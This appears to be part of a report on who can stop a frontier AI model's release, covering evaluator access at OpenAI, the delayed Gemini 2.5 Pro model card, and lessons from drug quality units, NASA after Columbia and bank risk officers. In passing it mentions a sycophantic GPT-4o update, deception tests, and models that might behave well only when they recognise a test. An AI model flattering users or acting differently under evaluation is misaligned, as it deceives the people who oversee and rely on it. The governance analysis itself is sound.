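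A company can reasonably keep some control over evaluators' access, because it has to protect its models from theft and a temporary visitor with unlimited access would be an attractive target for spies. It has less reason to choose which employees an evaluator can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report carried by MPR News that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, said he had asked colleagues why the company was still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more.

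OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, but its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* begins to set some, with rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. The agreements allow much more time than METR and Redwood Research had when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, their investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own.

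thezvi makes a more basic criticism. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what an outsider would most want to know after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. METR's first project is also narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour it had proposed. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

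One term of the Transluce agreement could strengthen the safety function inside OpenAI. Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and can take disputes about access there too. The SSC appears to have no staff of its own and depends heavily on evidence that the company prepares. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests for deception missed half the cases, the SSC would have a technical reason to refuse the next model, and management couldn't remove that finding from the report. But the first pilot isn't tied to a particular launch, and the SSC doesn't have to act on the findings.

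METR can't stop a launch at Anthropic, so it has to rely on publicity. In November it published an assessment of how much the company was using AI to speed up its own research, which led some people to call for new regulation, according to NPR. Managers who know such a report is coming may listen more carefully to their own safety staff. None of the evaluators at OpenAI can stop a launch either.

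### The five questions

1. Who could stop the release? Google's councils could refuse to approve the safety case for a model that had reached a danger threshold. Nobody is known to have had the power to hold back Gemini 2.5 Pro because its card was missing. The European Commission can now order a company to withdraw a model, but outside evaluators can't.

2. What evidence counted? Google relied on internal tests that it described only in general terms. SB 53 requires a summary of the evidence at launch without setting a standard that the results must meet.

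3. Who could override the objection, and did anyone record it? No account describes an objection inside Google to launching without the card. Under SB 53, a company has to explain changes to its framework, but it has no general duty to publish the reasons for overruling its safety staff.

4. Who could act after release, and how fast? Google could have published the card at any time and took 22 days. California can seek penalties in court, which usually takes much longer, while the Commission can restrict or recall a model.

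5. What did the public learn? Google eventually published its test results, but had still not named its outside testers or said whether governments were among them by June 2025. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic without permission. Readers of the OpenAI assessments should at least learn what the company held back, even where they can't see the evidence itself.

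## What drug makers, banks and NASA did about the same problem

METR and the other independent organisations that evaluate AI companies' models can report a danger but can't stop a launch. Older industries have also had to decide who can refuse to go ahead. US law lets a drug factory's quality staff reject a batch that production wants to sell, and it requires large banks to have a risk officer who reports to both the board and the chief executive. After the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, investigators proposed that NASA take the power to grant safety exemptions away from the people running the schedule.

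### Why a factory can't sell a failed batch

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires every US drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit must also approve any procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.

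Suppose a factory makes 200,000 tablets of a heart medicine. The label promises 50 milligrams per tablet, and the specification allows between 95% and 105% of that amount. The laboratory finds only 92%. A hospital is waiting for the order, and the production manager thinks the shortfall is harmless. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* determines what happens next:

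1. The warehouse keeps the tablets in quarantine until the quality unit releases them, so nobody can ship them during the argument.
2. The unit has to reject the batch because it failed its specification. The hospital's need for the medicine makes no difference.
3. The production manager can propose reprocessing the tablets, but only with the unit's approval, and the reprocessed tablets must meet the specification.
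4. The company must investigate the failure and put its conclusions in writing. The investigation has to cover any other batches or products that may share the fault, including those already on sale.

The production manager would also need the quality unit's approval to widen the limits to 90%. She can't keep retesting until a sample passes, either. If a bad batch has a 20% chance of passing any one test, it has about a 67% chance of passing at least one of five. The laboratory must keep complete data from every test, and the first failure requires an investigation even if later tests pass. An AI company could similarly make a model look safer by rerunning a safety test with slightly different prompts and reporting only the best score.

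The quality unit comes close to having the final decision, the highest of the five grades of authority. The rule has no procedure for a chief executive to override a rejection, and the unit can't approve a batch that has failed. But the section that creates the unit doesn't specify who its head reports to or protect the head from dismissal. The unit also judges only whether a batch meets its specification. Regulators decide separately, mainly from clinical trials, whether the drug is safe and effective enough to sell.

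### Who could waive a requirement at NASA

A safety specification offers little protection if people working to a deadline can exempt themselves from it. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. NASA's design requirements prohibited such debris, but investigators found foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which they had images. Foam loss seemed less dangerous after each safe landing, and managers came to treat it as something to repair between flights.

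Stopping to fix the foam would also have taken time. Months before the accident, a large piece had come off during another flight, but managers kept the shuttles flying, partly because they wanted to finish a section of the International Space Station on schedule. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the investigation, said every manager denied any schedule pressure, while the workers all reported a lot of it. Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, quotes him as calling this "a complete miscommunication". A chief executive who says nobody is rushing the safety team may likewise be sincere but wrong.

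The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's technical standards. Only this authority could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a standard. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

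"The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, in a report by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick. Another member said at a press conference that the new authority could stay within NASA if it was separate from the programme responsible for the schedule, according to a transcript published by SpaceRef. By that standard, an AI company could have its own independent safety team, but the team could not report to the head of the product it reviews.

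Some OpenAI testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update in April 2025. An independent engineer with the power to define an anomaly could have classified what they noticed as one, and someone would then have had to explain the model's behaviour before releasing it.

A drawback of this arrangement is that engineers who are not responsible for the schedule have little reason to grant a waiver, since nobody will blame them if a flight doesn't happen. The board accepted that deadlines were "an important management tool" and asked NASA to check regularly whether the added risk of meeting them was acceptable.

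The board required NASA to produce a detailed plan for the technical authority before flying the shuttle again, but did not require the authority to be in place by then. A NASA review of the findings, *Organizational Structure*, said that the agency's safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence".

### The bank risk officer

A bank has no laboratory test for whether its investments as a whole are too risky, so US banking law mainly defines the risk officer's position and duties and doesn't list what the officer must reject. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), a company that owns banks and has at least $100 billion in assets must appoint a chief risk officer with experience of large, complex financial firms. The officer oversees the company's limits on risk and reports weaknesses and new dangers.

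The bank's chief risk officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The committee must be independent, receive a report from her at least quarterly, and keep full records of its decisions. Her pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks, which would rule out, for example, a bonus that depended on approving more loans. Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025) describes both reporting lines as current law.

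If the chief executive dismisses her warning, she can take it to the committee without going behind his back. But the section gives her no veto over individual investments, and it doesn't require the chief executive to get the committee's consent before removing her. It also sets no deadline for filling the post if she leaves.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, had no chief risk officer for more than seven months in 2022, the year before it failed in March 2023. Laura Izurieta stepped down from the post on 29 April 2022, after the bank had talked to her about leaving. ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) reports that she then took a transitional role that included helping to find her replacement. Her successor, Kim Olson, started in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus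 for Fed, Lawyers* (2023).

Interest rates rose sharply during those months, which was dangerous for a bank with a lot of money in long-term bonds. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond with 1.5% annual interest. If new bonds start paying 4%, a buyer will offer only about $80 for the old one. The bank can wait ten years and get its $100 back, unless its depositors want their money sooner and it has to sell. Many of SVB's deposits were uninsured, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

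Before the bank failed, its supervisors had found problems deeper than the vacancy. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) published a letter that it and California's financial regulator had sent to SVB's board on 31 May 2022, about a month after Izurieta stepped down. The regulators wrote that SVB's independent risk staff either had too little "authority and stature" or had failed to use it well. The directors on the risk committee had held no private sessions with the chief risk officer and relied heavily on the chief executive to judge her performance. Managers' risk committees could only advise.

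SVB's risk officer was therefore meant to have an independent route to the board, but the chief executive still strongly influenced how the board saw her. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the failure on leaders who mismanaged basic interest rate and liquidity risk, a board that didn't hold them to account, and the Fed's own supervisors, who didn't act forcefully enough. A risk officer in the job that summer might have given a clearer warning, but there is little reason to think SVB's leaders would have acted on it.

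### Three lines of defence

The supervisors had assessed SVB's "three lines of defense", a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes the model and applies it to AI companies.

| Line | Its job | Who would do it at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Operating staff | Make the product and manage its risks day to day | Research leads and product managers |
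| Risk and compliance staff | Advise the operating staff, monitor them and challenge their decisions | A chief risk officer's team and the legal department |
| Internal audit | Check whether the other two lines work, and report to the board | A team independent of management |

Safety researchers are hard to place in this scheme because they both build safeguards and criticise other people's. Schuett would generally keep technical safety and ethics teams out of the second line, since they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. But in the earlier cases these teams did much of the challenging, so a company that followed his advice would need a new team for that work or risk losing it.

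Most AI developers seemed to lack internal audit when Schuett (2023) argued for it in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. A chief risk officer reports to them on how large the risks are, and an internal auditor tells them how far to trust that report.

In the invented launch from the first section, the head of safety reported that a chatbot had encouraged patients to stop taking their medicine. An auditor would ask why the company's standard tests included no questions about medicines, who chose the tests, and whether the board knew about the gap, but she would not decide whether to delay the update. She could also verify that the company follows its own safety policy and give worried employees someone outside management to talk to. OpenAI's board safety committee could benefit from an auditor because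 it appears to have no staff of its own.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4. He thinks an auditor would plausibly have found flaws in its methods, and that fixing them could have taken weeks or months more. He thinks this delay might have benefited both the company and society, because rushed releases are expensive. Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

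Schuett also warns that senior managers can capture the auditors through informal influence. An auditor who hopes to become a vice-president may soften a report without anyone asking her to. For this reason, he recommends using outside auditors as well. Capture is more likely because few people know both auditing and advanced AI, and an auditor who can't follow a technical argument has to trust the engineers she is checking.

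The arrangement existed on paper at SVB but still failed, and the bank's supervisors found weaknesses in all three lines. The internal auditors had left the risk function out of their plans for 2020 and 2021, despite signs that it was weak, and the board's audit committee did not effectively challenge them. Schuett also quotes a complaint about the model itself, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Critics worry that each line relies on the others to catch mistakes.

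### How strong is the evidence?

Companies have adopted the three lines model far more widely than researchers have tested it. Schuett (2022) cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in which 75% said their organisation followed the model. The survey excluded people who had never heard of the model, so the true share was probably lower. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk, and calls the lack of evidence surprising.

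He did find some evidence for internal audit. One survey covered 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited ones in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. Comparing units within a company removes some differences, such as national laws and the company's overall finances, but the study measured managers' perceptions, and an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing risk. Companies also tend to audit units that worry them, and a unit that has just had an unusually bad year will often improve without an audit.

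A study of Denmark's 500 largest companies found that those that followed the practices of the first two lines more closely also performed better financially. The practices may have helped, but profitable companies can also more easily afford risk staff. Either way, high profits don't show that customers or the public are safer.

The effect of these arrangements is hard to test even in banking, where they have been used for years and losses are easy to measure. In a 2021 survey in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of financial institutions said they had adopted the model. That leaves few banks for comparison, so researchers would have to measure how well each bank applies it. Even then, a bank with cautious directors will probably both take fewer risks and hire a stronger risk officer, so a link between strong risk officers and small losses wouldn't prove that the officers prevented any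 losses. The case for copying these arrangements therefore rests mostly on reasoning about incentives and on investigations of particular failures.

### What would work for an AI model

An AI model differs from a drug batch in ways that matter for anyone who has to approve it.

| | Drug batch | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Written limits for identity, strength, quality and purity | Limits for some known dangers, but no complete definition of good behaviour |
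| Change | Each batch should match the last | Each update is meant to behave differently, and staff can edit a system prompt in minutes |
| Sampling | Tablets from a well-mixed batch are much alike | Conversations differ, and a long one can go wrong where a short one doesn't |
| Withdrawal | The company has to trace and recall tablets it has shipped | The company can replace a model on its own computers, but can't take back one that people have downloaded |

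These differences make the AI reviewer's job harder, except for the ease of replacing a model on the company's own computers. Schuett points out that developers can't test for every relevant capability and that some capabilities are discovered long after release. Future models might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

An AI company can still borrow the drug rule for harms it already knows about. It could reject any new version that encourages patients to stop their medicine more often than the old version did in 1,000 staged conversations. But a reviewer who could enforce only such limits would have approved the flattering GPT-4o update, so reviewers also need the power to object on their own judgement. People can reasonably disagree with those judgements, so somebody senior has to be able to settle disputes. Automatic rejection with no override therefore suits a short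 list of measured harms, but not the rest of a model's behaviour.

A separate reporting line doesn't require a complete specification, because the head of safety can tell directors that she has an unexplained result and needs two weeks, even if nobody predicted that result. To avoid SVB's mistake, the directors would have to meet her regularly without the chief executive and judge her performance themselves. Her dismissal would also need their approval, which the bank rule doesn't require.

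Written overrides would also suit AI companies. Drug makers must record and justify every departure from a written procedure, and NASA's waivers were formal decisions that someone could examine later. An AI executive who wanted to launch against the safety team's advice could sign a page stating the objection, the reason for proceeding, and the evidence that would lead to a rollback. This would take about an hour and rarely delay a launch. It might also make the executive think harder, since a court or the board could read it later.

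The third feature worth copying is a protected budget. The Columbia board wanted headquarters to fund the technical authority directly. Warwick reports that the shuttle's budget and workforce had shrunk by 40% over the preceding decade. At an AI company, the budget would have to cover salaries and also computing power, which Jan Leike said his team at OpenAI had struggled to get. A board could reserve a fixed amount for safety tests and forbid product managers to take it back before a launch. The EU's code already asks companies to give risk staff adequate resources, but whether a company has done so is easier to dispute than whether it has reserved a fixed amount.

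AI companies could also copy drug makers' duty to investigate related batches. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, it restored a version from March that was sycophantic too. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to check whether the March version shared the fault. Companies wouldn't have to list in advance everything that might go wrong, because the investigation starts from a failure that has already happened.

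### The five questions

1. Who could stop the release? A drug maker's quality unit can stop a batch, and must do so if the batch fails its specification. The shuttle programme could waive its own requirements before the Columbia accident. The bank rule lets a chief risk officer go to the board but doesn't let her block a deal.

2. What evidence counted? One result outside the agreed limits is enough to reject a batch of tablets. NASA's managers gave too much weight to a run of safe landings. SVB exceeded some of its own internal risk measures, but its board did not make senior managers fix the problem.

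3. Who could override the objection, and did anyone record it? The drug rule provides no override for a failed batch. The Columbia board wanted only the technical authority to grant waivers. A bank's risk committee must record its decisions, but the rule doesn't separately require the chief executive to write down why he rejected the risk officer's advice.

4. Who could act after release, and how fast? Drug makers must keep records that let them find and recall every lot. A shuttle crew had few options after launch, so the Columbia board asked for ways to inspect and repair damage in orbit. SVB's supervisors gave it three months to produce plans for fixing its risk management, and the bank failed about six months after that deadline.

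5. What did the public learn? Drug makers must show their records to inspectors, but the manufacturing rule doesn't make them publish a rejected batch. The Columbia board published its findings and asked NASA to report to Congress every year on its reforms. The supervisors' letter to SVB was confidential, so depositors could read it only after the bank had failed.
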